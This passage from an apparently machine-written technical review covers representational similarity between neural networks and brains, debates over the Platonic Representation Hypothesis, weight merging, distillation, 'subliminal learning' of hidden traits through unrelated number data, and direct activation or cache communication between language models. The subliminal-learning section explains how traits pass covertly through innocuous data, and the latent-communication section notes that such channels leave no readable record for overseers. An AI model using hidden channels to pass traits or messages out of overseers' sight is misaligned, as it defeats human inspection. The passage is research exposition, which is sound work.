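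These patterns were highly consistent from person to person, and no network reached that consistency. The networks with the best ordinary scores often did not have the best patterns. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be among the best on both measures, most regions had few candidates left, and the V-JEPA models were eliminated for most regions. For six regions, the patterns also resembled the layout of nerve fibres in 1,065 other people more closely than chance would explain.

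The test penalizes a layer that also matches other regions that are distinct in the brain. This matters for a theory of how the cortex works, but not for someone who only wants to predict a voxel's activity. Höfling and colleagues accept that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a predictive tool.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Functional Alignment Space*, also describe networks by their scores across brain regions. Their 45 networks formed tight clusters for vision, sound and language. Video, sound and text require different experiments, so the fMRI collections also differed, which could explain part of the clustering.

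*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) compares how brains and networks respond to a change, such as the step from an inanimate object to an animal. Separate linear maps predict how this step changes brain activity and how it changes the network's activations. If the two systems represent the step in the same way, translating the predicted brain change into the network's space should give the predicted network change. A mismatch of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 is the level expected by chance.

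Kamitani simulated a brain that encoded five properties: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. One network encoded only the two positions, and another encoded only the other three. A score based on the best-matching pair of directions in canonical correlation analysis (CCA) was about 0.99 for both networks. The new measure gave mismatches of about 0.02 for the properties each network encoded and 0.57 for those it lacked.

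Kamitani then applied the measure to fMRI recordings of five people looking at photographs and to three image classifiers. Of the six main properties tested, animacy had the lowest mismatch, 0.39, and the next lowest was 0.52. Changes in simple visual properties matched best between early visual areas and early layers, while changes in meaning matched best between higher visual areas and deep layers. The final test used only 50 photographs. Kamitani also defined the changes with embeddings from other networks, such as CLIP, so the measure can detect only changes that those embeddings represent.

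## Whether capable networks converge on one representation

Separately trained networks often share enough geometry for vec2vec to translate between text models without paired examples, and for word vectors from language models to steer image models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that such agreement arises because networks trained on different data, with different objectives and in different modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text), are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They predicted that the agreement would grow.

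The Platonic hypothesis goes further than what Bansal and colleagues called the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks are alike, as Tolstoy said of happy families. Networks could be alike because they all learned the same quirks of their training data, but the Platonic hypothesis adds that their common representation reflects the world that produced the data. Images and texts are like the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all the prisoners see of the objects casting them.

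### Four premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
2. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one.
3. Among the solutions that fit the data, deep networks tend to find simple ones, and larger networks have a stronger tendency to do so.
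4. Images, texts and other data come from the same world, so the best representation is the same for all of them.

The preference for simplicity is essential to convergence because a larger network has more ways to compute the same outputs, so size alone could make representations less alike.

To make the fourth premise precise, Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world of separate events. Each event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the dot product of two embeddings in the best such learner equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

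PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b together. Suppose waves make up 10% of observations and sand 20%. If they were unrelated, 2% of pairs would combine them. If the true figure is 8%, their PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39. In this world, images of waves and sand occur together exactly as often as captions about them. An image model and a text model therefore learn the same dot products, and so the same geometry.

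Real captions omit most of what a picture shows, and no picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They suggest that the information shared by two kinds of data and the capacity of each model limit how far the representations can agree. Their hypothesis also excludes systems built for one narrow task, which may do better with shortcuts than with a model of reality.

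### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, objective and training data. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard visual benchmark they could solve, and measured the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group. The strongest models had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They again used the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with ten neighbours per item. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and more detailed captions also increased agreement. But the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open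 whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a real difference.

Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that science looks for universals, so cases where models agree are more compelling than cases where they may not. Alexei Efros, who had advised three of the four authors, replied that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most data. Yao and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations it ignores.

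### Chance scores in wide and deep networks

Gröger and colleagues questioned the similarity scores themselves. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from their university, EPFL, Gröger's co-author Maria Brbić recalls that they began by asking why two random models that have never seen data should score as similar at all.

For CKA, the reason is the width of the layers. Suppose that two unrelated layers have d units each, that n items are tested, and that every activity is an independent random number with a variance of 1. Each of the d² entries of YᵀX is then a sum of n random products, with a mean square of n, so the numerator of CKA is about d²n. XᵀX has d diagonal entries close to n and about d² others with a mean square of n, and so does YᵀY. This makes the denominator about dn² + d²n, and

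CKA ≈ d²n / (dn² + d²n) = d / (n + d)

When d is much smaller than n, this is close to d/n, the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derive. With 1,024 items, two unrelated layers score about 0.11 if each has 128 units and 0.8 if each has 4,096. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on width.

Depth adds to the problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs to choose from, while models with 80 and 40 layers offer 3,200. Even for unrelated models, the best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. If M is the number of pairs, μ the average chance score and σ its spread, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum is at most

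μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if they have nothing more in common.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues apply their shuffling test to the whole procedure, which they call null calibration. They shuffle one model's items 200 times, using the same order in all its layers, and repeat any search for the best pair of layers each time. If τ is the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed, and the original score s has a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

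s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.83 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.25 if the threshold is 0.8.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on the 1,024 captioned images with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | After calibration |
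|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

A version of CKA that gives weight only to small distances showed no agreement after calibration. The models' representations therefore matched in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same geometry also have the same neighbours, while the reverse need not hold.

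The table alone doesn't rule out some convergence in overall geometry, since it shows a correlation of 0.45. Gröger and colleagues say only that they found little evidence for it. Huh and colleagues had already reported a very weak trend with CKA and relied mainly on nearest neighbours, so the correction affects their main result less than it affects later studies that used other scores.

Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation for the effect of width. They suppose that every item has a few attributes, each with its own direction in activation space. They confirmed with sparse autoencoders that these directions overlap less in wider models, so the similarities between items depend more on the attributes and less on accidental overlaps. Wider models would then really be more alike. This may be part of the explanation, but calibration is still needed, which shuffles real activations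 and doesn't assume they are random.

Their account also explains how two models can have the same nearest neighbours for an item but different distances between items. Any good model places two items that share many attributes close together, but each model can give the attributes different weights, which changes the distances.

### A gallery of 15 million

The nearest-neighbour result depends on how many items are searched. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, called galleries. It compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion weights.

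| Neighbours counted | Gallery of 1,024 | Gallery of 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the gallery, at 1% of its size, the score stayed stable.

The decline occurs because larger galleries contain more close matches. A gallery of 1,024 images might include a dozen cars, so the ten nearest neighbours of a car picture are mostly cars in both models. A gallery of millions contains many thousands of cars. The nearest neighbours in the vision model may then be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model are captions that name the same make of car. The two sets no longer overlap, even though both are reasonable matches.

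Chance agreement also falls as the gallery grows, but in the original test it contributed less than 0.01 to the score. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries, so a large gallery does not by itself make the score collapse.

In a gallery of one million, stronger language models no longer agreed better with DINOv2 than weaker ones did on the ten nearest neighbours. They did agree better when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% instead.

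### Whether the surviving agreement is local

Gröger and colleagues call a score local if it depends only on each item's nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours are about 1% of a gallery of 1,024 items. The same share of a gallery of 15 million would be 150,000 items. Two models that agree on a neighbourhood that large may share broad categories, such as cars or birds, without agreeing on anything finer. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that the agreement that survived calibration and the CKA trend that didn't both reflect the same coarse overlap.

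This restricts the Aristotelian hypothesis to neighbourhoods of a certain size, where agreement still increases with capability, but it doesn't undermine the calibration. A supporter could add that a score of 0.008 is far above the chance score, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours in the largest gallery. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every scale, so an overlap of about 1% is evidence of only partial agreement, even if it is very unlikely by chance.

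A better defence of the Platonic hypothesis is that short captions leave out information the vision model gets from the image. If no caption mentions the angle of the photograph, a language model can't group cars by angle. Huh and colleagues had predicted this kind of limit.

To test this defence, Koepke and colleagues used the labelled photographs of ImageNet with generated captions of up to 500 words. They switched to scores that didn't fall as this gallery grew. Longer captions raised agreement up to about 100–250 words and then made little difference. Measured by CKA, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as well as vision models agreed with each other, but measured by RSA, only 51–58% as well. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of each representation, and 0.55 when they included all directions. The models therefore share a broad layout of the categories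 but arrange much of the rest differently.

The result within single ImageNet classes fits less well. The distinctions there are finest, yet RSA reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, a higher share than for the whole collection. A 500-word caption also cannot describe everything in a photograph, so missing information may still explain part of the gap. But if it were the main cause, agreement should have kept rising as the captions grew longer.

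Koepke and colleagues also tested the original prediction on 55 language models, including recent ones. Newer models continued to improve on tests of reasoning and knowledge without aligning more closely with the vision model DINOv2. A line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average alignment would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision model might have limited the alignment, although alignment also levelled off with larger versions of DINOv2.

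### When training determines a representation

Similarity scores can't show why networks should agree. A branch of theory called identifiability asks when a training objective determines a representation, and up to which changes. The standard result for language models concerns the final layer. If f(x) is the final activation vector for a text x and g(y) is the output vector of token y, the model assigns the token a probability

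p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Suppose that a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length, gives the same probabilities for every text. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value for some reference token y₀ gives

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Each token gives one such equation. If the vectors have M entries, M tokens with linearly independent differences are enough to solve for f(x), and the solution is a fixed matrix times f′(x). The two representations therefore agree up to a linear map. The condition on the tokens is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and its vectors have on the order of a thousand entries.

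Some objectives determine the representation even more closely. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) cites a proof by Zimmermann and colleagues that, under certain conditions, contrastive learning determines a representation up to a rigid map, which preserves distances.

These results apply only to models that reach the best possible solution or have identical outputs, and real models do neither. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations. For example, an image classifier could arrange its labels in a circle. A picture's activation vector points towards its label, and longer output vectors for the labels make the classifier more certain. A second classifier could have the same labels in a different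 order. With long output vectors, both give the correct label almost 100% of the time, yet for many orders no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001. The classifiers disagree about which wrong labels are the next most likely, but the probabilities of those labels are so small that the disagreement barely affects the divergence.

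Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, gave a similar result. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. Their losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the divergence between the two networks' predictions was about 1.1, which isn't small. The representations also had only two dimensions, which left few ways to arrange the classes other than around a circle.

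Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter measure of the difference between outputs, based on logarithms of probabilities. When the difference by this measure is small enough, the representations must be similar. The trained CIFAR-10 networks weren't close enough for this guarantee to apply. In small artificial tasks, wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations, which supports the premise about size.

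### A theorem for images and text

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They analyse JEPAs trained to bring the embeddings of two related inputs, called a positive pair, close together. A second requirement, such as that the embedding's dimensions be uncorrelated and have equal variance, keeps the network from giving every input the same embedding.

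The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which every image or caption reveals the exact state. It also assumes that any two states form a positive pair as often among images as among captions. Training the image model and training the text model are then the same mathematical problem, with the same solutions. If the best solution is unique up to a rotation, the two models learn the same representation up to a rotation.

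The theory suggests choosing positive pairs that share a scene and little else, such as two captions by different people. Two parts of one caption also share its wording, which no image model can capture. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has this weakness, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation.

In their experiments, a text JEPA trained on 21.6 million samples agreed with DINOv2 as closely as a next-token model trained on 900 million samples from the same collection did. A larger JEPA with 109 million weights reached a nearest-neighbour score of 0.184 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 660 times as many weights. So agreement between modalities depends heavily on the training objective and data, and increasing model size alone is an inefficient way to improve it. However, these scores come from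 the small gallery, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies to them too.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) objects to the assumption that the solution is unique. If every observation reveals the state and both members of a pair show the same scene, each pair links a state only to itself. Any function of the state then gives both members the same embedding, so training does not favor one function over another.

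Two models can solve the training problem perfectly and still learn uncorrelated embeddings. For example, if there are three equally common states and each embedding is a single number, one model could assign the states 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both sets have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but they are uncorrelated, and they remain so after a change of sign, the only "rotation" of a single number.

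The theorem can still apply if the pairs also link different states, such as one beach scene with another. But the experiments don't meet its conditions exactly, because a caption reveals only part of a scene, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that better pairs improve alignment, but not as confirmation of the theorem.

### Hard tasks and minimal networks

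Yamins and Nayebi study two networks that solve the same task. Their theorems make precise contravariance, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. This idea resembles the first premise of the Platonic argument.

The theorem that weak alignment implies strong alignment relies on the kinks that nonlinearities create. A ReLU unit's output has a kink where its summed input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove that kink. So if two networks agree up to a linear map both before and after the nonlinearity, their kinks must occur in the same places, which means their individual units match.

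This applies only to used units, whose sums cross zero for some inputs and whose outputs affect the next layer. If every network of a given design needs at least m used units in a layer to solve the task, then in a layer with d units, at least a fraction m/d must have a match in the other network. For example, if the task needs 600 used units and the layer has 1,000 units, at least 60% must match.

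A second theorem shows that if two networks agree linearly at a late layer, their units must also match at the layer before it, and so on back through the network. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It requires minimal networks, in which no unit duplicates the work of others, and it can fail for exceptional combinations of weights. Such combinations would have zero probability if weights were chosen at random, but trained weights aren't chosen at random.

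Yamins and Nayebi argue that the theorem depends on how many units a layer needs for the task, relative to its width, rather than on the total number of weights. This is their reply to the apparently serious objection that real networks have far more weights than they seem to need. A typical vision transformer has layers 768 units wide, which isn't many for describing every kind of photograph. Language models also keep improving as they get larger, so at least some of the added capacity is useful.

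They therefore guess that the required fraction is often moderate or high, but they haven't measured it. Researchers could estimate it by removing units or training narrower networks. Methods such as SliceGPT, which compress trained models, suggest that many layers have some spare capacity.

The version of zippering for imperfect agreement also gives a weak guarantee in deep networks. If e is the error at the late layer, the fraction of units that match with accuracy θ in an earlier layer r is at least

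1 − e² × (product of L² over the layers in between) / ((1 − θ)² d_r)

where each L limits how much the error can grow in one step backwards, and d_r is the number of units in layer r. Suppose that L is 2 in each of ten steps, the layer has 1,000 units and the required accuracy is 0.9. The error then has to be below about 0.003 before the formula guarantees a single match. Yamins and Nayebi didn't calculate L for real networks, so nobody knows how useful the bound is in practice.

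In transformers, the single-unit results hold for the hidden units inside each block but not for the residual stream, which can be rotated freely. Two networks' residual streams should therefore agree only up to a linear map.

None of this proves the Platonic hypothesis, because image classifiers and text predictors have different tasks. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement between such models than between two solutions to the same task, and they regard the evidence for the hypothesis as mostly empirical so far.

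### One picture, two ways to draw it

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance produces good representations. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and computes the pixel's colour, so running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Researchers can display each hidden unit's activity as a picture in the same way, to see how the network builds the final image.

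Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual training method, to teach another network to draw the same skull. Its output was the same, but its hidden units looked completely different.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles a single concept in several disconnected pieces, as if a program contained many slightly different copies of the same code. It is entangled because the pieces affect things that should be independent. For example, the units in an image generator that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The bred networks had much less of both problems. When the researchers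 varied individual weights, these networks were far better at changing one meaningful aspect of the picture at a time.

This result casts doubt on the premise that training finds simple solutions. But drawing one picture is a very narrow task, and the Platonic argument relies on networks that have to perform many tasks. Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper about a toy domain and only hypothesize that large models have the same problem. Even if they do, separately trained models could still converge, because the same training method might fracture their concepts in similar ways.

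## Passing learned knowledge through weights, outputs and activations

Networks can learn from one another even when their representations agree only partly. The main ways to pass knowledge between them, through weights, outputs and activations, differ in how much the two networks need to have in common.

| Channel | What the networks need in common | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same design and matching units | Potentially the whole skill |
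| Outputs | The same possible outputs, or text that both can process | Behaviour on the inputs used for training |
| Activations | The same basis, or a map between the two | The state produced by one input |

### Averaging weights

Identical copies of a network can pool what they learn. Each copy processes different data and computes how every weight should change. Every copy then applies the average of these changes, which is the step a single network would have taken after processing all the data, so each copy learns from all the data.

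Geoffrey Hinton often contrasts how neural networks and people share knowledge. Copies of a large model can exchange updates to billions of weights. One person's connection strengths would be useless to another because no two brains have the same neurons and connections, so people have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which Hinton estimates carry about a hundred bits each.

The weights of separately trained networks can't simply be averaged, even if the networks have the same design. Network A from the earlier example has hidden units 2x₁ and x₂, with output weights of 2 and 1. Suppose a second network has the same units and output weights in the opposite order. Both networks compute 4x₁ + x₂, but averaging their weights produces two identical hidden units, each computing x₁ + 0.5x₂ with an output weight of 1.5. The merged network computes 3x₁ + 1.5x₂. For the inputs (5, 0) and (0, 10),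 the originals produce 20 and 10, while the merged network produces 15 for both. Swapping the second network's units before averaging gives back A.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, introduced three algorithms that search for such a reordering in real networks. After reordering, they could move in a straight line between the weights of two independently trained image classifiers without any rise in loss. They argued that trained networks often lie in nearly a single region of low loss after reordering, but they also found a counterexample.

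To merge more than two networks, the original procedure matches each network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad network, because the networks in it haven't been matched to each other yet. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results.

Reordering neurons isn't enough to match two transformers, because their residual streams can also differ by a rotation. In practice, people mostly merge language models fine-tuned from the same base model. These models largely keep the base model's basis, so they don't need matching.

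### Distillation

Outputs work between networks of any design. In distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularized in 2015, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. It typically minimizes

Σ p_T(y) log [p_T(y) / p_S(y)]

where p_T(y) and p_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to output y. A teacher might classify a photograph as a dog with 90% probability, a wolf with 9% and a car with 1%. These numbers contain the information that this dog looks more like a wolf than a car, which the label "dog" alone leaves out. A student can also learn from text that the teacher has written, which carries less information because it contains only one chosen token at each position.

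A student can improve through distillation without acquiring the teacher's features. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for every token. They trained crosscoders on a small reasoning model before and after distillation, together with its teacher. They found 42 features largely specific to one of the three teachers and 30 largely specific to another, and the student acquired none of them. More than 98% of the student's frequently used features had activation rates that changed by less than 20%. Among the largest changes with one teacher was a feature for the word "Wait", which became active 35% less often, close to the teacher's own rate.

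This suggests that the student mainly learned when to use features it already had. But crosscoders tend to miss small differences between closely related models, so they could have missed a few new features.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that outputs can also carry things nobody intended to teach. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

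1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answered "cat" if it came from the same base model as the teacher, and generally didn't otherwise.

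The theoretical explanation starts from the weights that the two models share. Suppose that learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output on the unrelated data changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. A student that still has the original weights and takes one gradient step to match these outputs changes its own weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

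Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If the teacher's outputs have changed at all, the student moves partly in the same direction.

For example, suppose the trait depends on the first of two weights, and the teacher has raised that weight by 0.1. The output on a list of numbers rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 4 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.3 higher. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains in small steps closes this gap by raising its two weights by 0.036 and 0.048. Its first weight therefore moves 36% as far as the teacher's did. In a student with different starting weights, the output might fall by 3 for each unit of the first weight, and that student would match the same rise by lowering its first weight.

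*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this with handwritten digits. The teacher learns to classify digits but also has extra outputs that aren't trained. The student trains only on random noise and learns to copy only the extra outputs, yet it then classifies digits far better than chance. Transfer improves with the number of extra outputs, as the theory predicts, because each one gives the student more information about Δ.

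*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the student's first step, so later steps may not stay aligned, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait in language models' activations. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifted its activations mostly along one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations similarly. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. This also helps explain why traits can fail to transfer between different models. Steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen produced under the same trait, so training on those numbers would not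 push OLMo to learn the vector.

### How far subliminal learning depends on a shared origin

Nief and colleagues doubted that the effect was robust. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that freezes the weights and learns a correction matrix of limited rank. It was also weak when the rank was very low or very high. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the weakness at low ranks to the choice of learning rate. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1, where the student named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning on the same 25,800 examples. Full fine-tuning can also transfer the trait, but it needs far more data.

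A more important qualification concerns the shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data or their whole design. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any of the control students did, which had learned from unbiased models' numbers.

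| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. Part of the signal in Pythia was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the teacher's frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer within the same model remained. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, so the mechanism may vary between models.

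When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the probabilities of animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, there was almost no transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one when animal names were excluded.

Skills can also pass through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model was trained to count letters, reaching 97.6% accuracy, and then answered ordinary instructions. A student built from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student built from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as without the training.

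### Sending activations

A model that communicates in text has to reduce its internal state to one token at a time. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while an activation vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each is 65,536 bits. Much of the vector may hold nothing the receiver needs, but several groups have tried to send activations directly.

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) tests a way to pass an activation vector from one language model to another. Model A runs up to layer 26, and its vector for the last token replaces model B's last-token vector at the same layer. B then continues from there. In one test, A received a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and B had to name the country where Alice was. With two copies of a 3-billion-weight Llama model, B was right 0% of the time without communication,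 69% with a text message and 78% with the activation. A single model given the whole prompt was right 84% of the time.

Here the activation must have carried the answer, since B had no other source for it, but the models were copies and so had the same basis. Ramesh and Li also paired different models on reasoning tests. Passing activations scored higher than a text debate on most of these tests and used less than a quarter of the computation. Adding a linear map fitted on 3,072 sentences raised scores on four of seven tests and lowered them on the other three. Both models received the same question in those tests, so a better score doesn't prove that B learned anything from A.

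Newer methods usually send the key-value cache, where a transformer stores a key and a value for each token at each layer. When the transformer processes a later token, it compares that token's query with all the keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. A model that receives another's cache can therefore attend to the other's entire context instead of relying on a single vector.

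*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models with a trained network called a fuser. Both models process the question, and the fuser combines their caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A gate selects which layers to change. The two language models stay frozen while the fuser trains on 500,000 examples. For a Qwen3 receiver with 0.6 billion weights and a Qwen2.5 sender with 0.5 billion, accuracy on a general knowledge test was 35.5% without communication, 41.0% with text and 42.9% with the fuser. An answer took 0.40 seconds with the fuser and 1.52 seconds with text.

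The drawback is that a new fuser must be trained for every new pair of models. This one had 478 million weights, almost as many as the receiver.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

Much of the improvement from Cache-to-Cache doesn't depend on a second model's knowledge. Across four tests, the receiver's average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 48.0% with a different model as the sender. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver instead, it still reached 46.4%.

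Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether a cache's content matters by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. They first studied LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of the same model. When only the sender knew the facts needed to choose among four answers, accuracy was about 100% with the right cache and 23–25% with a cache that lacked those facts. On ordinary tests, which the receiver could solve alone, the Qwen3 models scored less than 2.8 points higher with the right cache than with a wrong one. On one medical test, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4.

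In the same kind of test with private facts, the published Cache-to-Cache fuser transferred no detectable information about the specific question. The test is harsh because the fuser was trained on pairs of models that had both read the same text. Still, the result means that the fuser's benchmark scores aren't evidence that it transmits private knowledge.

A message's content sometimes matters on ordinary tests too. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) examined a 15-point gain on difficult mathematics problems. A message about a different problem produced 8.3 of those points, and the other 6.7 depended on the message being about the right problem.

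Other work from 2026 reduces the resources needed to share caches. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends caches without any training, but only between models whose caches have the same dimensions, and its tests used models with the same tokenizer. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) transfers caches between model families with a trained map. From Qwen 3 to Llama 3, it averaged 63.5 on 17 tests, compared with 43.5 and 30.5 for two earlier methods adapted to the task. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), the receiving model first describes the information it needs. With this method, one pair of models dropped 75% of the cache and still scored 14.7 points higher than when using text on questions that require many facts.

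None of these methods leaves a readable record, as text does. Fu and colleagues see this as a possible privacy benefit, since the models can cooperate without exposing the text, but it also makes it harder to check what information the models exchanged.

### A common format

If every pair of models needs its own map in each direction, ten models need 90 maps. With a common format, each model needs only one map into the format and one out of it, or 20 in all.

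Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed in 2008 about whether sharing learned knowledge between AIs would be practical. In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that AIs of different design could hardly trade what they had learned. Two systems might each form a concept of an apple but encode it differently, so relearning something would usually be easier than importing it. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies tend to start out in many incompatible forms and later become standardized, and that systems able to share would outcompete the rest.

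Yudkowsky's point still holds for weights, which move easily only between closely related networks. But he underestimated how easily one could translate activations, at least between networks as similar as today's language models. Hanson's standards have arrived mainly as text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) calls text the only representation that all models share, and cites a controlled study in which internal states performed as well as text but never better.

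Eric Drexler proposed a richer standard in *QNRs* (2021), short for quasilinguistic neural representations. A message would be structured like a sentence, but with vectors in place of words, so it could express finer shades of meaning. AI systems could build large shared collections of these messages, search them and combine their contents, and people could at least partly inspect the messages.

Researchers have since built more modest systems. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) connects models that accept images as well as text. Each model gets its own codec, a small network that converts between the model's internal states and a shared space. Maps fitted on a common set of texts align the separately trained codecs. The receiving model takes in the message through the input it normally uses for images. This design avoids a separate fuser for every pair of models, but the messages are vectors that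 people can't read and that lack the sentence-like structure Drexler wanted.

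## Turning activations into words

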